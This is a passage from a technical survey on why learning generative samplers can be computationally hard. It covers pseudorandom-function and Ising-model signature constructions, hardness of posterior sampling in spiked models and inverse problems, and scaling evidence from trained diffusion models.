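The Gaussian sampler is wrong by more than 1/2 in total variation, but we cannot test for pancakes efficiently by running a learner that is accurate in total variation on the unknown data and studying its sampler's outputs. As Song explains, the pancakes problem is hard even for an algorithm with a perfect sampler for the unknown distribution. Such a sampler only supplies more samples, and the problem already allows as many samples as an efficient algorithm has time to read.

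This is puzzling, because a program that generates pancakes seems to need some information about u. To prove hardness, one would have to extract that information from the program itself, as Song's test does from a diffusion model's score estimates. Other programs may contain nothing comparable to those estimates, and Song leaves open what one can extract from them.

With sparse rank-one matrices, it takes about n² steps to check whether an output has rank one and exactly k² nonzero entries of size 1/k. The nearly zero matrices from a collapsed diffusion sampler fail this check, and they are also far from the target in both distances. However, this target is easy to sample directly, so the example shows a limitation only of diffusion samplers. To prove that every sampler fails visibly, we would need a target whose samples are easy to check but hard to produce.

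### Learning from examples alone

The first hardness result for every sampler is the pseudorandom function example in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994). Each sample consists of n random bits z followed by f(z), where f is a pseudorandom function that returns n bits.

Suppose an efficient learner could produce a good sampler from such examples. We could then break the pseudorandom function f by distinguishing it from a truly random function. We would query the function at random inputs to create training data, run the learner, draw an output (z, y) from its sampler, and query the function at z. If the function were f, we would usually find y = f(z) at an input that was not in the training data. If it were truly random, y would be correct at a new input with probability only 2^(−n).

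This proof needs only the sampler's outputs, because anyone who can query f can check them. Risteski and Vuong note that a sampler that outputs 2n uniformly random bits passes every efficient test that doesn't query f, although only one string in 2^n is a possible sample.

Distributions whose densities are hard to learn are not necessarily further examples of hard sampling, because they can still be easy to sample. Kearns and colleagues called a program that computes probabilities an evaluator, and a program that produces samples a generator. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that either can be converted into the other with unlimited computing time. In polynomial time, the conversion can fail. Let G be a known pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to 2k. Sampling from its outputs is easy, but a polynomial-time evaluator would distinguish them from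 random strings, nearly all of which have probability zero, and this would contradict G's pseudorandomness.

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions for which learning an evaluator is feasible but learning a generator is not. The reverse can also happen, so the cryptographic lower bounds for densities and scores of Gaussian mixtures don't show that samplers for these mixtures are hard to learn.

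Xiao, in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proves that if learning to classify examples from efficiently samplable distributions is hard, then learning to generate is hard too. However, *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) constructs a class of functions for which learning to sample takes polynomial time, even though no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the functions' values online with few mistakes. The result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

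### Small neural networks as targets

Pseudorandom functions are unusual sources of data. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) studies whether simpler generators are also hard to learn. In its setting, an unknown neural network turns standard Gaussian noise into data. The learner may output any distribution close to the target in total variation and doesn't have to recover the network.

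The networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Efficient algorithms exist for learning networks without a hidden layer. Chen, Li and Li show that for networks with one hidden layer, every statistical-query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries, even if each output coordinate uses only about log d/log log d hidden units. For d = 10,000 this is about four, ignoring constants. Earlier lower bounds applied only to networks with at least two hidden layers and polynomially many units.

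Like the pancakes, the hard targets are Gaussian in every direction except a secret direction v. Along v, their first m moments match those of a Gaussian almost exactly, so a statistical-query algorithm needs about d^(cm) queries for some constant c > 0. The hardest part of the proof is matching the moments without enormous weights. Chen, Li and Li start from a network with nearly infinite weights and change it gradually by following a differential equation that keeps the moments fixed.

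Statistical-query bounds avoid the problem with black-box access because they count queries and ignore computing time. Two targets with clearly different secret directions barely overlap, so a sampler close to one cannot be close to the other. A search with unlimited computing time could therefore find the secret direction v by comparing the learned sampler with every candidate, without making another query. So obtaining a good sampler takes as many queries as finding v.

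This hardness result applies to every kind of sampler, but only when the learner uses statistical queries. Statistical-query bounds can suggest barriers that other algorithms overcome, as they do for tensor PCA. No efficient statistical-query test can tell these targets from Gaussian noise, so failures are again hard to detect.

### Embedding a signature scheme in an Ising model

Risteski and Vuong's targets are hard for every efficient learner, and anyone can check their samples. The targets are Ising models, in which a configuration x of n spins, each +1 or −1, has probability proportional to

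exp(½ xᵀJx + hᵀx).

The symmetric matrix J contains the interactions between spins, and the external field h biases each spin individually. The difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J, λ_max − λ_min, measures the strength of the interactions. When it is below 1, known algorithms sample efficiently given J and h, and Koehler, Lee and Vuong showed in 2025 that polynomially many examples are also enough to learn to sample.

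Groups of spins behave differently above and below the threshold of 1. Suppose there is no external field and every entry of J is β/n, so the eigenvalues of J are β and 0. About half the spins are +1 when β is below 1, but when β is above 1, a clear majority have the same sign, which can be either +1 or −1. At β = 1.05, about 68.5% of the spins have the majority sign. A large group with a stable majority can store a bit, and connected groups can represent a computation.

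Risteski and Vuong use this to represent the verifier of a digital signature scheme. The owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. The scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm can forge a signature on a new message without the secret key, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of its choice.

The construction takes four steps:

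1. Write the verifier as a circuit of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Assign one spin to each bit of the public key, the message and the signature, and one to each gate's output.

2. Choose J and h so that any gate error makes a configuration extremely improbable. Pairwise interactions are enough for this. For a gate with inputs a and b and output c, one suitable penalty is ab − 2(a + b)(1 − c) + 3(1 − c), which is 0 when c is correct and at least 1 when it is not.

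3. Add strong external fields that fix the public key and set the circuit's final output to "valid". A typical sample now contains a random message, a valid signature on it and every intermediate step of the verification.

4. Replace each spin with a large block of spins whose majority plays its role. This is necessary because the interactions from the first three steps are far too strong. A strong interaction between two of the original spins becomes many weak links between their blocks.

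To keep λ_max − λ_min at or below a chosen γ slightly greater than 1, each block has β = (1 + γ)/2. Each spin has at most one link to another block, of strength at most (γ − 1)/8. For γ = 1.1, this gives β = 1.05 and links no stronger than 0.0125. By a perturbation bound for eigenvalues, the links together cannot raise the difference above γ.

Suppose an efficient learner could sample from these models. A forger would obtain signatures on random messages and run the verifier on each, recording every gate's output. These records are samples from the model of step 3, up to a negligible error. The forger would convert them into samples from the final model, compute J and h from the public key, and give everything to the learner. A fresh sample from the learner would contain a valid signature on a new message, which is a forgery.

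In the conversion, the block majorities follow the original distribution only up to a relative error of a few percent, which would add up over many training examples. The forger corrects this by discarding some examples at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the final model overweights or underweights them. The remaining examples are accurate enough, and an efficient algorithm fills in the individual spins of each block.

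Giving the learner J and h does not help, because anyone can compute them from the public key. The targets have efficient samplers, since the owner of the secret key can sign random messages and apply the same conversion, but finding such a sampler from the parameters and examples is hard.

Risteski and Vuong use a signature scheme that Waters published in 2005. Every message has the same number of valid signatures, and the signer chooses one at random, so the signed messages have the right distribution. The scheme is secure if the computational Diffie–Hellman (CDH) problem is hard in certain groups. The problem is to compute g^(αβ) from a group element g and its powers g^α and g^β, without knowing α or β. Other suitable signature schemes would work too. A large quantum computer could solve the CDH problem with Shor's algorithm, so the theorem limits only classical learners.

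### Repeating or inventing

The theorem also shows that, on a target from this family with a random key, an efficient learner's output almost always either repeats the message of a training example or falls in a set of configurations, most of them with invalid signatures, that the target almost never produces. Under the usual form of the CDH assumption, the probability of any other output is exponentially small in a power of the number of spins. Risteski and Vuong call the first outcome memorisation and the second hallucination.

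The target assigns almost no probability to the training messages and the invalid configurations, but the learner's outputs are almost always one or the other. The total variation error is therefore close to 1, its maximum.

A sampler can memorise in this sense without copying its training data exactly. In Waters's scheme, anyone with a valid signature can produce a fresh one on the same message, and the individual spins in each block can also vary. A sampler could therefore keep producing new configurations that contain only messages from the training data, and a search for exact duplicates would not detect this.

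Even so, an efficient test can expose the failure, which means these learners fail by the weakest standard too. The test recovers the public key from the training examples by majority vote, runs the verifier on the new output and checks whether the output's message is in the training set. Uniformly random spins would fail verification, whereas in the pancakes example noise passes efficient tests.

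The same argument rules out sample amplification, which Axelrod and colleagues introduced in 2020. An amplifier takes k samples and returns a larger number whose joint distribution is close to that of independent draws. It does not have to produce a sampler, and for some distributions it can succeed with too little data for learning. If an amplifier turned k signed messages into k + 1 different valid ones, at least one would be new and therefore a forgery. With pancakes, by contrast, an amplifier could add a Gaussian vector to the list and no efficient test would detect it.

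Parameter learning remains easy for these Ising models because the total interaction on each spin is bounded by a constant, which allows known algorithms to recover J and h from data. A learner can therefore know the model and still be unable to sample from it. For other Ising models, however, Koehler and colleagues found that learning to sample is easier than estimating the parameters.

### Natural and artificial targets

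The theorem establishes a sharp threshold for Ising models as a class, but many individual models above it are easy to sample from. The model in which every interaction equals β/n is easy at any β, because one can compute the probability of each number of +1 spins, draw that number and place the spins at random. The hard models were built around a cryptographic circuit, and for a circuit with m bits in total the construction needs up to about m¹² spins, or 10³⁶ for 1,000 bits.

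| Targets | Assumption | What is hard | Does noise pass efficient tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rank-one matrices | Planted clique conjecture or low-degree prediction | Denoising, and sampling with some diffusion models | No |
| Gaussian pancakes | Hardness of lattice problems | Learning the scores | Yes |
| Random bits followed by f | f is pseudorandom | Learning any sampler from examples | Yes |
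| One-hidden-layer ReLU networks | None, but covers only statistical-query learners | Learning any sampler | Yes, for statistical-query tests |
| Ising models just above the threshold | Hardness of the CDH problem | Learning any sampler, even given the parameters | No |

Low-degree lower bounds cover sparse and spiked models from ordinary statistics, and they hold for polynomials without any assumption. But extending them to all efficient algorithms requires a prediction whose general form is false, and even then they concern only detection or estimation rather than sampling. The Ising theorem, by contrast, applies to every efficient classical learner under one well-studied cryptographic assumption, but its target distributions would not arise in practice.

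Gaussian mixtures would be a more natural target. Chewi and colleagues list as an open problem whether learning a sampler for mixtures with many components is cryptographically hard. In May 2026, Risteski and Vuong presented their result as an answer for Ising models, not for mixtures. The question is easier for statistical-query learners. Existing lower bounds for density estimation also apply to samplers, because one can turn a sampler into a density with unlimited computation and no further queries.

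The signature argument does not transfer easily to mixtures, because it requires far more valid outcomes than training examples, so that a fresh sample has to contain something new. If a mixture has polynomially many components, a large enough training set includes points from every component that matters, and a fresh sample is another point from one of them. Any hardness would have to come from learning the components' shapes. When the components are all spheres of the same size, learning a sampler takes only polynomial time. According to Chewi and colleagues, Diakonikolas and Kane showed this for bounded centres, and the algorithm of Do and Dao from the previous section allows arbitrary centres.

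For the standard planted sparse models, a theorem of this kind is impossible if the learner gets polynomially many samples. If each sample contains a new signal, a program can sample from the target exactly by drawing a signal and adding the noise. If all samples contain the same signal x, the learner can add them together. The sum of N independent observations of x at signal strength t is equivalent to one observation at strength Nt, so enough samples raise the signal above the algorithmic threshold. In planted clique, 60 random graphs on a million vertices with the same clique are enough to find it, because two vertices that are not both in the clique are almost never joined in all 60.

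With fewer samples, a statistical-computational gap in estimation may hardly affect sampling. In sparse PCA with n = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000, the hard range lies below θ = 0.1, ignoring constants. In that range, a sampler that ignores the hidden direction and outputs standard Gaussian vectors has a total variation error of at most about 0.023. The hidden signal matters much more when sampling the signal itself, given a single noisy observation of it.

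## Sampling from posteriors in spiked models and inverse problems

If estimating a hidden signal x from an observation y is computationally hard, then so is sampling from the posterior, because posterior samples must fit y and therefore contain information about x. By contrast, a sampler for sparse rank-one matrices can generate a new matrix without having to denoise one.

### From posterior samples to an estimate

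Suppose that x has length at most 1. Run a posterior sampler N times on the same y, and let x̂ be the average of the outputs. If the sampler is exact, x̂ approaches the posterior mean m(y) as N grows. Given y, the true signal and the N samples are independent draws from the same distribution, so

E‖x̂ − x‖² = (1 + 1/N) E‖m(y) − x‖².

A single sample therefore has exactly twice the smallest possible squared error, and the average of 100 samples has an error only 1% above the minimum. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that the error of a single posterior sample is also within a factor of 2 of the best estimate's under other error measures.

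Now let the sampler be imperfect, with outputs of length at most 1, and let ε(y) be the total variation distance between its output distribution and the posterior. As in the reduction for diffusion paths, the mean output is off by at most 2ε(y) and averaging adds at most 1/N, so

E‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ E‖m(y) − x‖² + 4E[ε(y)²] + 1/N.

If every efficient estimator's error exceeds the minimum by at least gap, then taking N large shows that every efficient sampler has a root-mean-square total variation error of at least √gap/2. For example, a gap of 0.04 implies a sampling error of at least 0.1.

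For the sparse matrix with n = 1,000,000, k = 10,000 and t = 300,000, nearly every posterior sample is close to x, but efficient denoisers recover almost nothing if the conjecture holds. An efficient sampler with a total variation error of 0.99 would still produce a matrix close to x in about one run in 100. We could run it 1,000 times, discard every output that isn't a valid sparse matrix, and keep the one that scores highest against y_t. This would recover x almost perfectly, and the chance that all 1,000 runs miss is below 1 in 10,000. The conjecture rules this out, so it implies that the total variation error of every efficient posterior sampler tends to 1.

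Unlike the reduction for unconditional diffusion, this argument uses only finished samples, so it also covers Markov chains and any other method.

Sampling from the posterior takes more than an accurate estimate of x from y, because the estimate is a single point and doesn't describe how the posterior spreads around it. A diffusion sampler can produce a sample from estimates, but it needs a sequence of them.

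### Where diffusion provably samples spiked posteriors

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Posterior Sampling in High Dimension via Diffusion Processes*, turn this idea into an algorithm for the spiked Wigner model. The data are a symmetric matrix

X = (β/n) θθᵀ + W,

where the noise entries have variance 1/n off the diagonal. The entries of θ are independent draws from a known distribution with mean square 1. In the notation of y_t, β² equals 2t/n, so the spectral threshold t = n/2 becomes β = 1.

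The sampler is a diffusion that gradually reveals θ. Its denoiser estimates θ from the fixed matrix X and the current state of the diffusion. AMP computes this estimate, starting from the top eigenvector of X. At each iteration, it multiplies the current estimate by βX, adds the diffusion's state, subtracts a correction based on the previous iteration, and applies a one-dimensional denoiser to every entry. For a fixed accuracy, the total computation grows like n².

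Montanari and Wu prove that this works when β is at least a constant β₀ that depends on the distribution of the entries. The entries may take finitely many values, or have a density whose logarithm has bounded curvature and whose tails are light enough. For any ξ > 0, suitable settings bring the root-mean-square Wasserstein distance to the posterior below ξ√n for nearly every X when n is large. Since θ has length about √n, the relative error is at most about ξ. If the entries are ±1, ξ = 0.1 allows about 0.25% of the signs to be wrong, so the total variation error could still be close to 1.

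For every β above the algorithmic threshold β_alg, AMP reaches the error of the posterior mean. Just below β_alg, specialists believe that no efficient method can reach this error, and if so, the averaging argument rules out efficient posterior sampling there. Montanari and Wu expect their sampler to work for all β above β_alg, but they give no value for β₀ and prove nothing for β between β_alg and β₀. The difficulty is showing that the AMP estimate is Lipschitz continuous in the diffusion's state. Without that property, small errors early in the run might grow out of control.

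If the entries of θ are random signs, there is no hard range, because the information-theoretic and algorithmic thresholds are both β = 1. The Markov chain guarantees available in 2023 required β < 1/4, where no method can estimate θ at all. In simulations with n = 1,000 and 500 diffusion steps, the diffusion sampler closely matched the theoretical predictions, even for quantities the theorem doesn't cover.

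Cui, Yu and Liu (2024) used the same approach to sample from linear regression posteriors up to the AMP threshold. They guarantee that the KL divergence from the posterior to the sampler's output grows more slowly than n. Montanari and Wu warn that such a bound can hold even when the two distributions are concentrated in different places. For example, if a sampler reaches the right region with probability only e^(−1,000), the divergence can be as small as about 1,000, or 0.1% of n when n is a million.

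### Phase transitions along the denoising path

Hard estimation problems can also arise along the path when the target is easy to sample by other means. *Sampling with flows, diffusion, and autoregressive neural networks from a spin-glass perspective* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2024; the journal version of their 2023 paper) shows where this happens in four models.

The spherical 3-spin model is a standard model of glasses. A configuration x has n coordinates of typical size 1. Its energy H(x) is a cubic polynomial with random coefficients, and its probability is proportional to exp(−H(x)/T), where T is the temperature. To take a diffusion step at signal strength t, the sampler must estimate x from the noisy observation y_t and the known random coefficients. Above a temperature of about 0.58, the coefficients are equivalent, for estimating x, to tensor PCA data with x as the hidden vector.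 So at each t, the sampler faces a tensor PCA problem with y_t as an extra noisy observation of x.

Let χ be the recovered share of the signal, so that the mean squared error per coordinate is 1 − χ. One iteration of AMP changes χ to

χ_new = I/(1 + I), where I = t + 3χ²/(2T²).

The term t comes from y_t. The other term comes from the random coefficients, which become more informative once part of x is known. AMP stops improving when χ_new = χ, which means that

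t = χ/(1 − χ) − 3χ²/(2T²).

If the right-hand side always increases with χ, there is one solution for each t, and AMP finds it. If not, some values of t have several solutions. AMP starts from χ = 0 and gets stuck at the lowest one, even when the best estimate corresponds to the highest. The right-hand side has derivative 1/(1 − χ)² − 3χ/T², which is negative wherever 3χ(1 − χ)² exceeds T². The maximum of χ(1 − χ)² is 4/27, so the derivative is negative for some χ exactly when T < 2/3.

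At T = 0.64, for example, the best estimate undergoes a first-order phase transition at t ≈ 0.092, jumping from χ ≈ 0.14 to χ ≈ 0.52. AMP's estimate jumps only at t ≈ 0.105, so at t = 0.1 its error is 0.82, while the smallest possible error is 0.47. A diffusion sampler has to pass through the values of t between these two jumps.

Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards more probable configurations, doesn't follow this path. Physicists predict that it samples efficiently down to T = √(3/8) ≈ 0.612, so it should succeed at T = 0.64. According to Ghio and colleagues, diffusion samplers and their deterministic counterparts, flows, fail at that temperature. Autoregressive samplers, which reveal the coordinates one at a time, must solve a different estimation problem, which becomes hard below T = √(1/2) ≈ 0.707.

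The table gives the predicted boundaries for all four models. In bicolouring, each variable gets one of two colours so that no group of five is all the same colour. In the sparse spike model, 8% of the entries of the hidden vector are nonzero, and the noise level is 1/β² in Montanari and Wu's notation.

| Model | Parameter | Monte Carlo or Langevin works | Diffusion works | Autoregressive sampling works |
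|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical 3-spin | Temperature | above 0.612 | above 0.667 | above 0.707 |
| Ising 3-spin | Temperature | above 0.682 | above 0.741 | above 0.759 |
| Bicolouring | Constraints per variable | below 9.465 | below 8.4 | below 8.4 |
| Sparse spike | Noise level | above 1.041, and at very low noise | above 1.08 or below 0.981 | above 1.069 or below 0.981 |

In the sparse spike model, the target is a posterior, and the ranking of the samplers reverses at low noise. Diffusion and autoregressive samplers work once the noise level is below the algorithmic threshold of 0.981. Local Monte Carlo methods are thought to need even lower noise because they get trapped among poor configurations, while diffusion samplers work with averages over configurations.

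The averaging argument applies between 0.981 and the information-theoretic threshold of 1.029. Between 1.029 and 1.041, no algorithm can recover the signal, even with unlimited computation, but physicists still expect sampling to be hard. So the averaging argument does not cover every obstacle to posterior sampling.

Mathematicians have proved the equation that tracks AMP and, in many cases, the formulas for the best possible error in the spin-glass and sparse spike models. They have also proved that the planted version of the spin model can replace the original in certain settings, and Ghio and colleagues assume that it can elsewhere. The bicolouring results rest on the cavity method, a reliable but non-rigorous technique from physics.

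The claim that no efficient denoiser beats AMP in the hard range is a conjecture, and the further claim that diffusion samplers must fail wherever there is a hard range is an interpretation. If Langevin dynamics samples efficiently at T = 0.64, then Montanari and Vu's counterexample applies there, and the predicted failure is limited to samplers designed to follow the ideal path.

In these models, every variable also interacts with distant ones. Ghio and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist for the same problems on a finite-dimensional lattice with short-range interactions, and they expect no exponentially hard denoising phase there.

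### An easy prior with a hard posterior

In an inverse problem, one reconstructs a signal from incomplete measurements, such as an image from a partial MRI scan. The linear version is y = Ax + noise, where A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns. A diffusion model trained on typical images can serve as the prior distribution of x. If this model denoises well at every noise level, sampling from the prior is easy, and one might hope that sampling from the posterior is too.

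Gupta and colleagues prove that this hope fails in general if one-way functions exist. Since most of cryptography needs such functions, this is about as weak an assumption as the field offers. Their construction hides the output of a one-way function f in a distribution over d coordinates, of which the experimenter measures the last m:

1. Draw a random string s of d − m signs. Make each of the first d − m coordinates a Gaussian centred far above or far below zero, according to the corresponding sign.
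2. Compute f(s), which consists of m signs.
3. Draw each of the last m coordinates from a Gaussian restricted to a fine grid of spacing ε. If the corresponding sign of f(s) is −1, shift the grid by ε/2.

Anyone can generate such samples by following the steps, and a small neural network can denoise them at every noise level. At low noise, the network recovers s from the first coordinates, computes f(s) and moves the last coordinates to the correct grids. At higher noise, the grids disappear and the last coordinates look like ordinary Gaussians. Noise with standard deviation ε already reduces the ripple in their density to about 5 parts in a billion, while s is still easy to recover. If the last coordinates were instead the signs of f(s), the denoiser might have to average over many possible strings at medium noise levels, which could be intractable.

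The measurement reveals the last m coordinates with noise well below ε, so posterior sampling requires inverting f. Given an output z of f, we choose the grid shifts according to z, draw a point from each grid, add the measurement noise and pass the result to the posterior sampler. The signs of the first d − m coordinates of the returned sample usually give a string s with f(s) = z. Gupta and colleagues show that even a roughly accurate sampler would invert f at least a quarter of the time, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard to invert.

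The posterior therefore has a hard range, although the prior has none. The measurement shows f(s) clearly but hides s, which never happens when Gaussian noise affects all coordinates equally. The theorem applies for any m between d^0.01 and d/2. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, posterior sampling can take time 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. If c were 1, a hundred measurements would require about 10³⁰ steps. Under the same assumption about one-way functions, rejection sampling, which draws from the prior until a sample matches the measurement, is close to the best general method.

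### Approximate posterior samplers

Actual posterior samplers can also fail simply because they approximate the likelihood. At each noise level, a diffusion sampler for the posterior needs the score of the prior plus the gradient of the log-probability of the measurement given the current noisy state. Calculating this likelihood exactly requires averaging over all clean signals compatible with that state. The popular Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) replaces these signals with their mean, and other methods replace their distribution with a Gaussian.

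In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compare these shortcuts with a calculation that uses the training set as the prior. The average is then a finite sum, which approaches the true value as the training set grows. They find that Gaussian approximations tend to settle on one peak of the prior too early. DPS gives the measurement too much or too little weight at intermediate noise levels, depending on a tuning parameter. Samplers can then assign the wrong probabilities to the possible reconstructions, or produce reconstructions that contradict the measurement. A prior with several peaks is enough to cause these failures, even when the measurement is linear and the correct posterior has a single peak.

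The one-coordinate example, where x is +1 or −1 and the denoiser is tanh, shows both kinds of error. The measurement is x plus noise of standard deviation 0.5. For a measured value of 0.2, the correct probability of +1 is 83%, but the DPS formula at full strength produces +1 in 93% of runs. For a measured value of 1, the likelihood term at the start of the run should be about 1, but DPS gives 4. Dividing the DPS term by 4 corrects the start but makes the term too weak for paths that drift towards −1, so about 9% of runs end there, compared with a correct probability of 0.03%. This problem is computationally trivial, so the failure of a posterior sampler is not in itself evidence of a computational barrier.

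### Sparse recovery with a diffusion prior

A different sampler avoids the intractable likelihood term and works in polynomial time for a classical inverse problem. In *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, Lee, Xu and Chi (2026) consider signals with n coordinates, each zero with probability 1 − s/n and otherwise a standard Gaussian. The data are m linear measurements with noise level σ, and the sampler accesses the prior only through its scores.

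At each noise variance v, the sampler's intermediate target is the noised prior multiplied by exp(−‖Ax − y‖²/(2(σ² + 2v))). The target's score can be computed without averaging over clean signals, because it is the noised prior's score plus an explicit term. The sampler takes one Langevin step for each target as v decreases from a very large value to a very small one. Finally, it sets the appropriate coordinates exactly to zero.

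If the data follow this prior, the output is within about ε + √E of the posterior in total variation, where E measures the error of the scores. This guarantee requires a number of measurements proportional to s, up to logarithmic factors, when A has independent random entries or consists of random rows of a suitable orthonormal matrix. Fixed matrices with nearly perpendicular columns require about s² measurements. For σ < 1, the number of steps is of order n⁶/(m s² σ² ε⁶), up to logarithmic factors.

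Lee and colleagues also consider a fixed signal that has k nonzero entries and need not follow the prior. If these entries stand out enough from the noise and the signal is not too large, the sampler recovers the signal with an error of about σ√k, which is close to the best possible.

This result is consistent with the hardness theorem of Gupta and colleagues. The coordinates here are independent, so the prior cannot encode a one-way function, and the measurements mix all the coordinates instead of hiding some completely. But a polynomial bound can still be impractically large. With s = 10, σ = ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000,000, the bound for independent random entries gives about 2.7 million measurements and 4 × 10⁴¹ steps, even after dropping constants and the logarithms in the step count. These numbers are sufficient, but the sampler may need far fewer.

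One advantage over classical sparse recovery is that the user doesn't need to specify the orthonormal basis in which the signal is sparse, because learned scores can contain that information. But the scores must be accurate where the sampler uses them. The quantity E averages their error over the intermediate targets, which concentrate near signals that fit the measurement. Such signals may be rare in the training data, so a low training loss does not guarantee a small E.

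## What the results imply for trained generative models

The hardness theorems concern sequences of problems of growing size, mostly with artificial target distributions. Those about diffusion samplers also assume a denoiser that nearly minimises the score-matching loss. A trained image or language model has a fixed size, learns from natural data and often relies on other methods. To apply a theorem to such a model, we have to check each assumption separately.

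### Networks of a fixed size

A polynomial-time lower bound has no strict consequences for any single value of n, because a large enough constant in the running time can cover all the work needed at that size. In the sparse rank-one example, the best known algorithms take about exp(k²/n) steps just below the spectral threshold, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, this is about 10⁴³ steps. For k = 5,000, it is about 7 × 10¹⁰, which a laptop can manage, although both cases count as hard in the theory. But if the omitted factor in the exponent is log n, the second figure becomes 10¹⁵⁰, so the formula doesn't settle which problems are hard in practice.

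Montanari and Vu tested their neural network at n = 350 and k = 20, where k²/n is only 1.1. Even with the extra log n, the exponential factor is below 1,000, so the theory gives no reason to expect prohibitive running times at this size.

When the exponent is large, bigger computers hardly help. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used up to 10²² operations to train a text-to-image model. A problem that needs 10⁴³ operations at k = 10,000 would take 10²¹ times as many, and doubling k to 20,000 raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷⁴ operations.

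The conditions of the theorem that smooth near-optimal denoisers fail are also hard to check at a single value of n. Any ReLU network with finite weights is Lipschitz continuous with some constant, so the smoothness condition restricts the network only if C stays bounded as n grows. Montanari and Vu consider this natural for networks with a bounded number of layers and suitable limits on the weights. For the mixed sparse target, near-optimality also requires that, below the threshold, the difference between the denoiser's loss and the loss from always returning zero shrink faster than 1/n, so training would have to become steadily more precise as n grows. At n = 350, 1/n is about 0.003, compared with a loss of 0.5.

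### Looking for a hard range in natural data

Montanari and Vu's theorems apply to a data set only if its denoising problem has a hard range. The distribution of photographs has no formula, so evidence for a hard range would have to come from measurement. One could train ever larger models on ever more data at a fixed signal strength t. If the denoising error levels off, the remaining error may be entirely the posterior mean's error, which no method can reduce, or it may also include a computational gap. A slower method that reaches a lower error would show that there is a gap.

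Such a method need not be a denoiser. If x takes discrete values, as stored pixels do, a classical identity from information theory gives its entropy as

H(x) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E‖m(y_t, t) − x‖² dt,

measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Any denoiser other than m gives a larger integral. The entropy is also the shortest average length to which a lossless code can compress the data. So if some compression program needs fewer nats than half a denoiser's integrated error, the denoiser must be suboptimal at some signal strengths.

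This comparison would expose the gap in the sparse matrix example. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the conjecture implies that every efficient denoiser has an error near 1 up to t = 500,000, so half its integrated error is at least about 250,000. By contrast, a simple program can recover u from a clean matrix and store it in about 63,000 nats. For natural images, one would also have to show that the difference persists as the denoisers grow, because undertrained networks would produce a difference too.

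The available image experiments do not settle the question. Chickering and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters and found that the loss closely follows

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + β,

where C is the training compute. The loss keeps improving predictably over three orders of magnitude, with no early plateau. But the fitted constant β is exactly where a computational gap would hide, because the fit cannot separate it from unavoidable error. The loss is also an average over noise levels, so a plateau in a narrow range could go unnoticed.

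*Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the lowest possible loss at each noise level for several image collections, treating the training images as the only possible images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, most leading diffusion models stay well above this optimum at intermediate noise levels. This gap is not a sign of computational hardness, because the denoiser that attains the optimum can be computed in one pass through the data. It averages the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy input. Closing the gap completely would also be undesirable, since a sampler with this denoiser would only reproduce its training set.

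### Text in different orders

Text allows a cleaner test, because the probability of a passage is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens (words or word fragments), whatever order they are predicted in. A perfect model would therefore have the same total loss in every order. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* with a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Its validation loss was 3.171 when it predicted the tokens from left to right and 3.245 when it predicted them in random order.

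At least the 0.074 difference in loss must be avoidable error. The model's left-to-right predictions define a distribution over whole passages, and summing it over every way to fill the hidden positions would give predictions with a loss of 3.171 in any order. The sum would, however, take exponential time.

It is less clear whether the difference persists at every scale. Kim and colleagues also trained separate models on fixed random orders and found that their loss scaled worse with compute than that of left-to-right models. Orders closer to left-to-right gave results closer to the left-to-right curve. They take this as evidence that many of the filling-in problems are computationally hard. But the curves cover a limited range of compute budgets, so they cannot rule out that random-order models would match left-to-right models at larger budgets. Current networks may also simply learn some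 orders more easily than others.

Lower confidence alone would be weaker evidence. *Informed Masking* (2026) reports that, when the same share of tokens is hidden, models reconstruct some parts of mathematical solutions and Sudoku puzzles much less confidently than others. Hiding tokens that later ones depend on may remove more information, and then even a perfect model would be less confident.

Fitted loss floors are no better as a test for a computational gap. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds a higher irreducible loss for diffusion language models than an earlier study found for autoregressive ones. In the fitted formula, this constant represents the entropy of the data, which cannot depend on the type of model. The difference might reflect a computational gap, but it could also come from different data or from the looser measure of likelihood used for diffusion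 models. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence against a barrier tied to one kind of noise. In 510 training runs with five noise types, the scaling curves roughly converged when compute was the constraint.

### What diffusion models learn first

Natural data may be easier than planted models because its simple patterns can help a network learn the complicated ones. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, studied the order in which networks learn simple and complicated patterns. They trained a U-Net, a standard image-denoising network, on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. During training, they tested it on "clones", Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as the real images.

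For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network had the same loss on the clones as on real images, so it was using only averages and pairwise correlations between pixels. Its loss on real images then fell below its loss on the clones, so it had begun to use higher-order structure. The same sequence appeared on CelebA, a collection of face photographs.

To explain this order, Bardone and colleagues analyse the mixed cumulant model, in which each sample has the form

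x = √β_u λu + √β_v νv + z.

The vectors u and v are two hidden directions, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The data vary more along u than elsewhere, so u shows up in the covariance. The noise z is weaker along v by just enough to keep the total variance there at 1, so v does not affect the covariance and first appears in the fourth-order statistics.

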